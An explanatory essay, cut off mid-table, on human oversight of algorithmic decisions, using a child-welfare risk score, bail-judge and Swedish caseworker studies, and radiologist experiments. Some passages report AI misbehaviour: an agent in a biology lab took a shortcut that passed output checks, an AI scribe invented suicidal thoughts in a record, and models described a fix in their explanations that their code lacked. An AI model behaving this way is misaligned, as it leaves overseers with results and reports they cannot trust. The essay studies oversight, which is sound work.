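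General knowledge of a system gives an overseer only a general reason to doubt its outputs. Signals that accompany each output, such as the system's stated uncertainty, give her information about the case in front of her. Uncertainty is different from risk. A risk of 50% might be based on thousands of similar families, half of whom had the outcome, or on three families that barely resemble this one, and a score out of 20 does not show which. Signals can also concern fairness. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a monitor that flags potentially unfair outputs as they appear, and suggests that users might in time learn to predict such outputs.

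But software computes these signals from the data it has. The county's model could properly assign high confidence to the 17, given its inputs, even if the household had changed on Tuesday.

### Manuals, warnings and handovers

The simplest oversight design that relies on knowledge of the system gives the overseer instructions for use. Someone tests the model and documents its inputs, limits and failure modes (the recurring ways in which it goes wrong). The template for documenting oversight by Gaube and colleagues has entries for all three. The lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at the Dagstuhl seminar that Langer and colleagues report on that the EU's AI Act gives the developer the main responsibility for working out the oversight measures. The developer either builds them into the system or leaves them for the organisation using it to carry out. But the instructions don't cover problems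 that appear after their last revision, so the official will learn of last month's double counting only if somebody at the county is watching the scores.

Overseers can learn to recognize a system's known failure modes through training. A trainer shows them examples of a failure mode, has them judge new cases, and then tells them where the model was wrong. Sterz and colleagues say that training overseers and displaying confidence scores have inconsistent benefits.

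A confidence score is worth displaying only if it is calibrated, meaning that the model is right in about 80% of the cases where it shows 80%. Another option is to show a set of plausible answers instead of one answer with a percentage. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets.

1. The county collects 99 past cases for which reviewers have settled the right answer: close the file, telephone the family or send a visitor.
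2. For each case, it notes the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. It finds the highest cut-off that at least 90 of those 99 probabilities reach. Suppose this is 0.3.
4. For a new family, it shows the official every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives 0.10 to closing the file, 0.35 to telephoning and 0.55 to visiting, she sees "telephone" and "visit".

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) notes that such sets contain the right answer with a probability the user chooses, here 90%, under minimal assumptions. The main assumption is that new cases resemble the old ones, and a faulty software update can make that untrue without anyone noticing. The guarantee is also an average across cases, so the sets might contain the right answer for 95% of ordinary families but only 60% of unusual ones.

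*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites experimental evidence that these sets can make people more accurate, and Sterz and colleagues report that accuracy rose on certain tasks when people had to choose from the set. But if an official has private information that makes closing the file the right answer, she can't choose it when the set leaves it out.

Other designs have the model pass a human the cases it is likely to get wrong. A crude version does this whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold. A more refined version, called learning to defer, also accounts for how accurate the human is. Developers train it on past cases that include both the official's answers and the correct ones. For each new case, it estimates how likely the model and the official each are to be right, and assigns the case to whichever has the better chance. On families new to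 the county, the model might be right 60% of the time and the official 75%, so the official would decide those cases. On families with long records, the model might be right 90% of the time and the official 80%, so the model would decide those.

Such a system can learn from the records that officials do well with new families, perhaps because they telephone somebody, but it has no access to what they hear on the phone. It can send the official the right type of case, but it can't pick out the one long-known family with a new aunt. When the system is confident and wrong, the case never reaches her. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* also notes that the method needs many expert answers and is tied to the experts who gave them. If the official resigns, the estimates describe someone who no longer works there. The paper proposes using conformal sets to allocate cases instead, which avoids retraining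 when the experts change.

Deferral also changes what the official has to know. She no longer needs to remember where the model fails, because the software picks the cases she must decide herself. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) points out that common designs of this kind have the human correct the output, not just abort the task. The official must therefore be as capable as the machine at the task, whereas recognising an error might otherwise have been enough. When the model hands over a case because the records are thin, she will probably have to find out about the family.

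### Which case is wrong?

The main objection to relying on knowledge of the system is that an official cannot tell from an error rate which case is wrong. This is correct if the error rate is all she knows. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory treats a person's ability to tell signal from noise separately from her readiness to report a signal. An official who hears that the model is worse than she thought may override it more readily, but she will override more good recommendations along with the bad. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging an AI system they knew to be usually but not always right, and found that giving them useful help was difficult.

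An official who knows how the system fails can narrow the search for errors. Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. The double counting affects the 200 families with earlier reports, and 70 of the wrong recommendations are among them. The error rate is then 35% in this group and under 4% everywhere else. The official could find 70 of the 100 errors by checking only those 200 cases.

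She still has to check them, though. If each decision is whether or not to visit, overriding the model for all 200 families would correct 70 wrong recommendations and reverse 130 right ones.

Different faults require different checks. To undo the double counting, she can remove the duplicate reports and have the score recomputed. Her override may then be sound even though she has learned nothing new about the family, which counts against the claim that knowledge of the person is always necessary, at least where the aim is to reduce errors. If the fault is a missing input, she learns only what to ask. She knows the model has no data on recent changes in the household, so she asks the boy's teacher who is looking after him now, and the answer gives her knowledge of the person.

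### When the system reads the case notes

Unlike a risk model limited to fixed fields, a language model can read the note of the teacher's call. If it does, the official is no longer the only one with information about the mother's hospital stay and the aunt's arrival. A chatbot could also ask the teacher questions and follow up on an unexpected answer, which would remove part of the advantage a meeting has over a form. Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* lists chatbots among the most common AI tools in the profession, along with virtual assistants, transcription software and tools that help write case records. Officials will still know things that nobody has written down, and things that people would tell only to someone they trust.

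A model can also fail to use a fact that is in its input. One family in the Canadian study had an activity about engaging with mental health services. A note recorded that a woman was in a hospital, identified by an acronym, and had been on a "Form 1", an Ontario form for psychiatric assessment. Llama 3.1 did not connect this with the activity. The model was already old by 2026, but the researchers needed one they could run locally because the notes were so sensitive. Newer models would probably do better with the acronyms.

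They might do no better with another case, in which the plan called for the agency to connect two separated parents with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated instead. The researchers had to discuss with colleagues at the agency whether this was progress on the plan. The colleagues said that management might not count it, but that caseworkers often go beyond their formal duties to build rapport. Part of the measured error rate therefore reflects disagreement about the right answer.

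Failure modes also change from one model to the next. Zhang and Coston asked language models to write code for risk models in child welfare, healthcare and employment, and checked whether the code dealt with decision dependency. They tested six models in August 2026 and added five newer ones that were available in September. Without a hint, none of the first six dealt with it in child welfare or healthcare. The newer models did so in 23% of child welfare responses but only 2% of healthcare responses. In employment, the rate rose from 20% for the first six to 78% for the newer models. An overseer who had learned in August that language models ignore past decisions would, a month later, have been badly out of date about employment but still nearly right about healthcare.

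The written explanations were not a reliable guide to the code either. In 86 of 150 child welfare responses without a hint, the newer models acknowledged the problem in the explanation but did not solve it in the code. Some responses said that the code predicted risk under past practice, which is useful to an official if she sees it. When the prompt described how decisions affect outcomes, the newer models nearly always produced suitable code.

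### When the system writes them

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time working with text. AI scribes, which record a conversation and draft the official note, have therefore spread quickly. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 British local authorities used one such tool in 2025. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society. Its researchers interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers in England and Scotland who had experience of these tools.

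One of those researchers, Oliver Bruff, presented the findings in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Most of the interviewees saved time, and many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. But one found that the AI had added signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned. Other records had the wrong names, or dwelt on the weather and the family pets rather than on the child's distress at the parents' arguments. Some social workers checked each draft line by line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes on it. Nobody admitted to letting errors through, though some had seen apparent AI errors in colleagues' records.

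The invented suicidal thoughts show that knowing the system may not be enough to find an error. The social worker could remove them because she had been in the room. An official who reads the record a month later may know that scribes sometimes make things up, but not which sentence to doubt. Unless the county has kept the recording, she needs to ask someone who was there. If a risk model uses the same record, the invention raises the score and also appears in the file she would use to check it, so the score and the file would agree because both reflect the same error.

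Subtle distortions are even harder to detect. Parker gives the example of a persistent gender bias in summaries, which a social worker might never notice in any single record. Finding it would require system-level oversight, but councils have no detailed data on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias, and many of their evaluations focus on time saved.

Scribes can also add to what an overseer knows about a person. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave a scribe to each of four South Korean social workers who visited older people at home. Over two weeks, the social workers reported that it brought up information they had missed in their interviews. The trial was tiny and relied on their own reports, but it is plausible that a person who is listening, watching and writing at once will miss something.

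The public seems to value human checks highly. In an experiment that Meers described at the webinar, English carers read about a care assessment in which a social worker took notes by hand, an AI tool wrote a summary that a social worker checked, or the tool wrote a summary with no mention of a check. Ratings were much lower on almost every measure when no check was mentioned. The carers rated the checked AI version above handwritten notes for transparency, but lower for treating the person as a person and not just a case. They were not told how long the check took.

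### AI agents in a biology laboratory

AI agents take a goal, make a plan and carry it out with software tools, so an overseer has to judge the procedure as well as the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. It names four components of effective oversight: adequate knowledge of the system's capabilities and limitations, sufficient observation of what it does, meaningful control over it, and timely intervention when it fails. Separating knowledge from observation is useful because an overseer may know that agents take shortcuts without seeing that a particular agent has taken one.

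In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then averaged across the flies. The results fell within the laboratory's tolerance, so the team at first thought the agent had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A check of outputs alone would have passed the agent, even though the same shortcut could have produced a badly wrong result with a less typical fly.

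Reviewing every step takes a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, about 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Ryo had an easier check for a different task, labeling when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. This check could still miss an error. One of the programming languages involved numbers data from zero and another from one, and an agent that overlooked this would shift every label by one frame and still produce a convincing plot.

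Ryo needed to know how flies walk and how agents make mistakes, but nothing about any particular fly. In the county's terms, that is expertise about kinds of case combined with knowledge of the system. The comparison is limited because the laboratory designed tasks with known answers and could repeat them, while the official gets one decision about the boy. The fieldwork also covers a few episodes in detail, so it can't show how often such errors occur or how many the team missed. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

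## When private information about a person improves on a score

The official who hears about the aunt appears to have a good reason to set aside the score of 17. Psychologists have argued about reasons like hers since 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' predictions about patients with those from simple statistical formulas. The formula did at least as well as the clinician in nearly all of the about twenty studies Meehl found. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, that conclusion has held up.

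Meehl allowed for an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the 90% estimate. The formula leaves out broken legs because so few professors have one on any given evening that a researcher would struggle to find enough cases to estimate the effect.

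The broken-leg example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify and nearly settles the question. Most of what an official learns about a family is weaker evidence. She has only the teacher's word that an aunt has moved in, and she doesn't know whether the aunt gets up in time to make breakfast. Meehl thought that facts this decisive were rare in clinical work, but an official who looks for them will probably find something unusual about almost every family.

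### A thousand families with the same score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a formal model of the problem. The model was designed for judges who decide on bail, but it carries over to the county office. *X* is the information that both the algorithm and the official can see, such as earlier reports on the family. *V* is private information, which only the official can see. *D* is her decision, and *Y* is whether the child will come to harm if nobody visits. The algorithm turns *X* into a score, *a*(*X*). The official estimates the risk herself from the score, *X* and *V*, and sends a visitor if her estimate is above her personal cut-off.

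*V* is useful only if it separates families that have the same score. Suppose 1,000 families share a score, and 20% of them, or 200, will come to harm unless someone visits. Each visit counts as a loss of 3 and always prevents the harm, which counts as a loss of 10. The total loss is 2,000 if nobody visits and 3,000 if every family is visited, so an official who has only the score should visit none of them.

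If she notices a cue in some of the families and visits those, the result depends on how common the cue is among families that will come to harm and among the rest.

| Whom the official visits | Visits | Cost of visits | Cost of remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Families with a cue present in 60% of harmful cases and 10% of others | 200 | 600 | 800 | 1,400 |
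| Families with a cue present in 30% of harmful cases and 20% of others | 220 | 660 | 1,400 | 2,060 |
| Families with a cue present in 20% of both | 200 | 600 | 1,600 | 2,200 |

A visit is worth making when the risk is above 30%, because 3 is 30% of 10. Among families with the 60% cue, the risk is 120 in 200, or 60%, so visiting them saves a lot. The cue present in 20% of both groups is noise, and acting on it costs 200 more than ignoring it. The 30% cue is real evidence, but it raises the risk only from 20% to 27%, which isn't enough to justify a visit. With these costs, a cue has to be about 1.7 times as common among the harmful cases as among the others before acting on it reduces the total cost.

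A cue can also be strong evidence across the county and still be useless to the official, because the score already reflects it. Suppose a parent's past arrest does predict harm, and the algorithm gives it the right weight. Two families can then both have a 20% risk for different reasons. One has an arrest on file and little else against it, and the other has no arrest but several worrying reports. If the official visits a family because of the arrest, she counts the arrest twice. If 200 of the 1,000 families have an arrest on file and she visits them all, she spends 600 to prevent 40 harms worth 400, and the total rises to 2,200.

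So whether a true fact about a person improves a decision depends partly on the model's inputs, and a list of them therefore helps the official. The example assumes, however, that the algorithm weighs its inputs correctly. Angelova and colleagues point out that many bail algorithms are deliberately simple and only roughly approximate the risk, so in theory giving extra weight to an input in *X* could help or hurt.

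The same arithmetic applies to the boy, except that his score recommends a visit and the aunt is a reason not to make one. Suppose half of the 1,000 families with a score of 17 would come to harm without a visit. Visiting them all costs 3,000. If a reassuring cue is present in 10% of the families who would come to harm and 60% of the others, the official can skip 350 visits. Fifty of those families would come to harm, but the total cost would still fall to 2,450. The official has no such percentages for aunts, though, so she has to guess, and the value of her private information depends on how good her guesses are.

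### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova and colleagues measured how good judges in a large American city are at such guesses. After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In this city the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or another arrest. This makes bail an unusually clean test, because the judges and the algorithm are supposed to predict the same thing. Each judge sees a report with two risk scores and a recommendation. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

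A judge may override the algorithm because she knows something it doesn't, or simply because she is stricter, even if she ranks defendants' risk the same way. To separate the two, the study compares each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them go on to commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest scores. If 10 of those would have committed misconduct, its rate is 12.5%, so the judge's discretion has raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. A judge who was stricter but ranked defendants the same way would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm.

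The 80 people the algorithm would release include some whom the judge kept in jail, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem using the court's rota, which in effect assigns defendants to judges at random within a shift, so every judge sees a similar mix of people.

1. They take all the defendants at or below a certain risk score.
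2. For each judge, they calculate what share of these defendants she released, and what share of the released committed misconduct.
3. They fit a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had gone home.
4. They repeat this for other scores, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate they need for the comparison.

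Across 37,855 cases and 62 judges, human discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, at equal release rates. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, but this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

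Among the people the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. An estimated 14.7% would have done so if the city had released everyone, so the judges seem to have jailed people who were, on average, safer than those they let go. The gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in the estimate, but even a gap of zero would mean that the judges chose whom to detain no better than chance.

Judges who did badly in the first half of their cases tended to do badly in the second half too, so luck does not explain most of the difference between judges. Experience doesn't explain it either, since the better judges had not served longer. They also overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, so they did not succeed by deferring to it more.

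### What the better judges attended to

To find out what the better judges did differently, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. They put a judge in the low-skill group only if the probability that she did worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, so the high-skill group includes some judges who probably did worse too. As a group, though, the high-skill judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's rate was 3.5 points above it.

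Both groups used the shared information in nearly the same way, and seem to have made the same mistake. Being on probation or parole already counts towards the risk score. Yet among defendants with the same score, both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release those who were already on probation or parole than those who weren't. This looks like the double counting of the parent's arrest in the worked example. The judges had all been trained in how the scoring worked and could look up the complete list of factors, so a list of model inputs evidently doesn't stop people from counting an input twice.

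Angelova and colleagues built a new model that imitated each group's decisions using only the shared information. The high-skill judges did better than their imitation, which suggests that they were making good use of information the model lacked. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs. When they departed from their usual pattern, perhaps because of some detail about the defendant, they mostly added errors.

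The judges' reports contained some private information, and the study recorded it. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a perceived threat to a victim, although these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges about what they consider when setting money bail, the high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on demographic facts, mainly race.

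Low-skill judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After a judge heard the case of a person arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the release rate for other defendants over the next four shifts fell by 5.6 percentage points among low-skill judges and hardly changed among high-skill judges. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and close to zero for white defendants. An official who spent last week on a terrible case of neglect may likewise see danger in the next file and mistake this for insight into the family.

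The high-skill judges' success has another possible explanation. They were more likely to attach conditions to a release, such as treatment for drug or alcohol problems, no contact with the victim, or supervision. If treatment helps people stay out of trouble, these judges may have had lower misconduct rates because they helped the people they released, not because they predicted better who was safe. Knowing that a defendant drinks would still have been useful, but for choosing the conditions of release. In the county office, the equivalent might be an official who learns about the hospital stay and arranges school breakfasts.

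Which facts officials should look out for depends on what the algorithm already uses, so the survey's findings don't apply to every score. In this city, substance abuse was private information because the algorithm did not use it. In Kentucky, a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two points to a defendant's risk score between 2011 and 2013 (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*, Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis). A judge who moved from this city to Kentucky and kept paying special attention to drinking could go from correcting the score to counting the same fact twice.

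### Swedish caseworkers and the unemployed

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, used the same method to study the Swedish Public Employment Service. The service's algorithm estimates how likely an unemployed person is to find work within six months. It recommends that people with good prospects look for a job on their own and that the others join a programme, which might offer coaching or training. A caseworker then meets the jobseeker remotely and makes the decision. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker will take it, so caseworkers are assigned almost at random.

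If a caseworker is good at spotting people who need no help, most of the people they leave to search for work alone will find it. Rambjer therefore compared the employment rate among people the caseworkers left to search alone with the rate the algorithm would have achieved if it had left the same share to do so. The caseworkers' rate was 1.3 percentage points lower, and only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. Rambjer's table shows the caseworkers half a percentage point above random assignment. The text says half a point below, but the table is consistent with the other figures.

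Caseworkers should have been able to beat this algorithm fairly easily. It classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The service could not check what jobseekers reported about themselves, and for lack of better data the algorithm relied heavily on facts about their postcode, whereas caseworkers could ask jobseekers about their circumstances.

But Rambjer doubts that the caseworkers were simply bad at predicting. When they turned down a recommendation for job search assistance, they had to record why. The table gives the main reasons for leaving a person to search alone, and compares the employment rate in each group with Rambjer's random benchmark of 55.6%.

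| Recorded reason | People | Employment rate compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Already working to some degree, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Good prospects of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already getting help from an organisation that employers and unions fund | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on the board of a company | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
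| Declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

A job that starts next month is the closest thing to a broken leg in either study. It is easy to establish and very informative, and the algorithm had no data on it. The caseworkers also did reasonably well when they relied on their own judgement that a person had good prospects.

The decisions in the groups with low employment rates probably reflect eligibility rules and jobseekers' wishes rather than failures of prediction. The service's criteria exclude people who sit on a company board or already get help elsewhere, so a caseworker who turned them away was applying a rule that the algorithm did not contain. When a jobseeker declined, the caseworker could have insisted but chose to respect the person's wishes. Anyone who measures these decisions by employment alone will count them as mistakes.

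It is unclear how much of the 1.3 points this explains, because the service recorded reasons for only some of the overrides. Rambjer's figures imply that caseworkers moved about 6,500 people out of programmes that the algorithm had recommended, and put about 11,000 people into programmes against its advice. Caseworkers did not have to give reasons for these 11,000 placements.

These caseworkers may have been trying to pick the people whom a programme would help most, who are not necessarily the people with the worst prospects. In the worked example, a visit always prevented the harm, so the official only had to find the families at highest risk. If a visit prevents the harm only half the time, acting on the 60% cue costs 600 in visits and prevents 60 harms worth 600 in total, so the official gains nothing from her private information about risk. She would need to know which families a visit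 would help. Bail is simpler in this respect, because jail prevents a defendant from missing court or committing a new offence outside, however risky he is.

The caseworkers may have been trying to help the right people, but there is little sign that they succeeded. Jobseekers whose caseworkers deviated more from the algorithm were less likely to have full-time work after six months. An average amount of deviation lowered the full-time employment rate by 1.4 percentage points compared with none. After a year the difference in employment was no longer statistically significant, though earnings were still about 3% lower. Some training may take longer than a year to help, but Rambjer could not follow people long enough to find out.

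The caseworkers also narrowed a gap between immigrants and natives, mostly by placing more natives in programmes. The algorithm recommended programmes to 16% of immigrants and 7% of natives, a larger difference than their actual job prospects justified, by Rambjer's measure. The caseworkers placed 15% of immigrants and 13% of natives. Deviations from the algorithm's recommendations were associated with lower employment among natives and no clear change among immigrants. Whether this was an improvement depends on how much one values equal access.

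### Strangers and narrow outcomes

These two studies suggest that a brief encounter with the affected person does little to help most officials oversee a decision. But both studies depend on as-if random assignment, which makes the comparison between officials fair and also means that the official is usually a stranger. The method would not work in an agency that kept families with officials who already knew them, so the results provide little evidence about what an official might learn through long acquaintance.

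The bail judges usually made their decision from the written report, before they had spoken to the defendant, the defence lawyer or the prosecutor. They then announced it at a hearing by video link that generally lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. Because the meeting mostly came after the decision, these judges are weak evidence that meeting a person doesn't help. Angelova and colleagues measured something closer to the value of a second-hand report.

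The Swedish caseworkers spoke with the jobseekers, so their results are better evidence about what an official can learn from a single meeting. But jobseekers in the Swedish system have no personal caseworker. At the next review, a jobseeker books another slot and will probably talk to someone else, so jobseekers and caseworkers have little chance to get to know each other.

This is a real limitation, but the studies are still relevant to oversight. An official with ten minutes, a file and a note of a phone call is much more like a bail judge than a teacher who has taught the boy for a year. Agencies that ask staff to check scores quickly should expect results like the judges', unless they have reason to think their staff are unusually good.

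Both studies also judge decisions by narrow outcomes. For bail this is fairly reasonable, since by law judges must consider only those outcomes. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with different definitions of misconduct, including one that weighted each offence by its cost to society, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm stayed at about 90%. They also checked whether the low-skill judges might have been giving up accuracy for racial fairness, but the more accurate judges tended to be fairer too. Still, arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they also depend on where the police patrol, and the studies don't count other benefits of release, such as a defendant keeping her job.

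The narrowness of the outcome measure matters more in Sweden, because the law and the service's instructions give caseworkers several things to consider. Rambjer counts a person as employed if they earn at least about 17,800 kronor a month. A caseworker who helps a man with a bad back find a part-time job he can keep has failed by that measure if the job pays less.

The bail study shows that some overseers with private information can make fewer errors than the algorithm alone. It doesn't show that they need such information, because nobody compared them with overseers who had only the model inputs. It is also evidence that some knowledge of both the person and the system is often not enough to improve on the algorithm. The judges had training in how the score worked and a page of facts about each defendant, and most of them still made worse decisions than the algorithm would have.

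The percentages are averages over each judge's decisions, so even a bad judge may make some good overrides. Suppose a judge overrides the algorithm 100 times. She is right 10 times because she knows about a broken leg, wrong 30 times because of a hunch, and the other 60 overrides have no effect. Her record is poor, but banning her from overriding would also prevent the 10 good overrides. The court would do better to let her override only for facts she can verify, provided she can tell them from hunches. The bail study suggests that most judges find this difficult.

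### Who takes the blame

Even an official with good private information may not act on it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a Kentucky law that changed judges' decisions without telling them anything new about most defendants. Judges could already see whether the state's scoring system rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the law added a recommendation against setting money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Defendants given money bail stay in jail unless they can pay it. Before the law, McKay reports, 90% of cases were rated low or moderate risk, but judges decided against money bail in only 32% of these.

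Defendants with up to 13 points were labeled moderate risk, and those with 14 or more were labeled high risk. A defendant with 13 points is barely safer than one with 14, but after June 2011 only the first received a recommendation for leniency. The difference in labels could also affect decisions, but it existed before the law. Albright therefore measured how much the gap in lenient decisions between defendants just below and just above the cutoff grew once the recommendations began. Lenient decisions rose by about 40% for cases just below the cutoff.

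Some of this rise may have happened because the law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the rest, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these marginal cases. As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge could see without a rating that they were low risk, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

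Albright's explanation is that once the legislature had recommended leniency, a judge who released someone could share the blame with the legislature if things went wrong. If a judge releases a man and he commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if she sets bail that he can't pay, nobody will ever know whether he would have come back to court. McKay gives the example of Keith White, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, and nobody can know whether that was necessary.

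This explanation fits the pattern, but Albright inferred it from the judges' decisions and did not observe their motives. Judges who wanted to respect the legislature's wishes, or who found it convenient to follow a default, would have behaved in much the same way. Other evidence suggests that pressure matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail judges who face competitive elections, found that just before the vote they were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Better information about defendants in the weeks before an election is unlikely to explain why the judges followed more of these recommendations.

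The effect on how many people were in jail may have been much smaller. According to a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), reforms in Kentucky and Virginia that aimed to keep low-risk offenders out of jail had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. Both findings could be true if, for example, many of the defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it anyway.

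The official in the county office has a similar problem, except that the recommendation she receives is for the harsher option. If she cancels the visit because of the aunt and the boy comes to harm, the file will show a score of 17, a recommendation to visit and her decision to override it. If she approves a visit that turns out to be unnecessary, the family will have a frightening afternoon and the file will show that she followed procedure. So she might approve the visit even if she is fairly sure it is pointless.

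## Experiments that change what the overseer is told

Bail judges and caseworkers differ in what they know, but also in how strict they are and how much they fear blame, so we can't tell from their records how one piece of information affected their decisions. In an experiment, researchers can give a fact to one group, withhold it from another and compare the decisions. Some have done this with facts about the case and others with facts about the AI system. Many of the models they used are now old, so the results are better evidence of how people use information than of how good AI is.

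### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), an AI model's estimate of how likely each abnormality was, both or neither. The history can clarify an ambiguous X-ray. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without a cough.

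Most of the radiologists read different patients' cases in each condition, but a group of 33 read the same 60 patients' cases under all four, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the cases. The researchers treated the averaged judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer and measured how far each radiologist's stated probability was from it.

Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists 4.0% closer to the standard. This was a small gain, about 0.01 compared with their average error of 0.22. Seeing the AI estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, although the model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The benefit of the history was not clearly larger or smaller when the radiologists also saw the AI estimate.

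The specialists who set the standard had also read the history, so a radiologist who read it might agree with them more often even where it misled them all. This is less of a worry because Agarwal and colleagues got similar results with several other versions of the standard.

### Why the AI estimates didn't help

The radiologists did not ignore the model. With its estimate on the screen, their own moved about 18% closer to it. This helped them when the model was confident that an abnormality was absent, and hurt them when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues describe a radiologist's final belief with an equation:

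log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading)

A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that adds to her own. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (*b* was less than *d*), which the paper calls automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

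Suppose one patient in five has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, which raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. The AI then flags the disease because of the same shadow. The flag adds no information, so she should stay at 50%. If she counts it as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%. If she also gives the AI only half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5), she multiplies by two, the square root of four, and arrives at 67%. Her neglect of the AI reduces her error in this case, but it makes her less accurate when the AI has detected something she missed.

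The researchers had told all the radiologists that the model used only the X-ray, shown them fifty examples of its output, and checked that they understood the instructions. Like the bail judges with their list of risk factors, the radiologists knew what went into the system and still seem to have counted some of it twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate.

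*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice. Like the radiologists, participants kept giving weight to their first judgement even though the AI was often more accurate.

The patient's history in this experiment came from a file, and none of the radiologists met the patient. The AI was also a 2019 image classifier that, unlike current models, could not read a doctor's notes.

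### Pricing a house the model hasn't seen

In an online experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses, a task ordinary volunteers know something about. They then saw a model's prediction and adjusted it. The model's inputs were the street, city, size, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half of the participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the model did not have.

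| | Average error without the photograph | Average error with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Person adjusting the model's prediction | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

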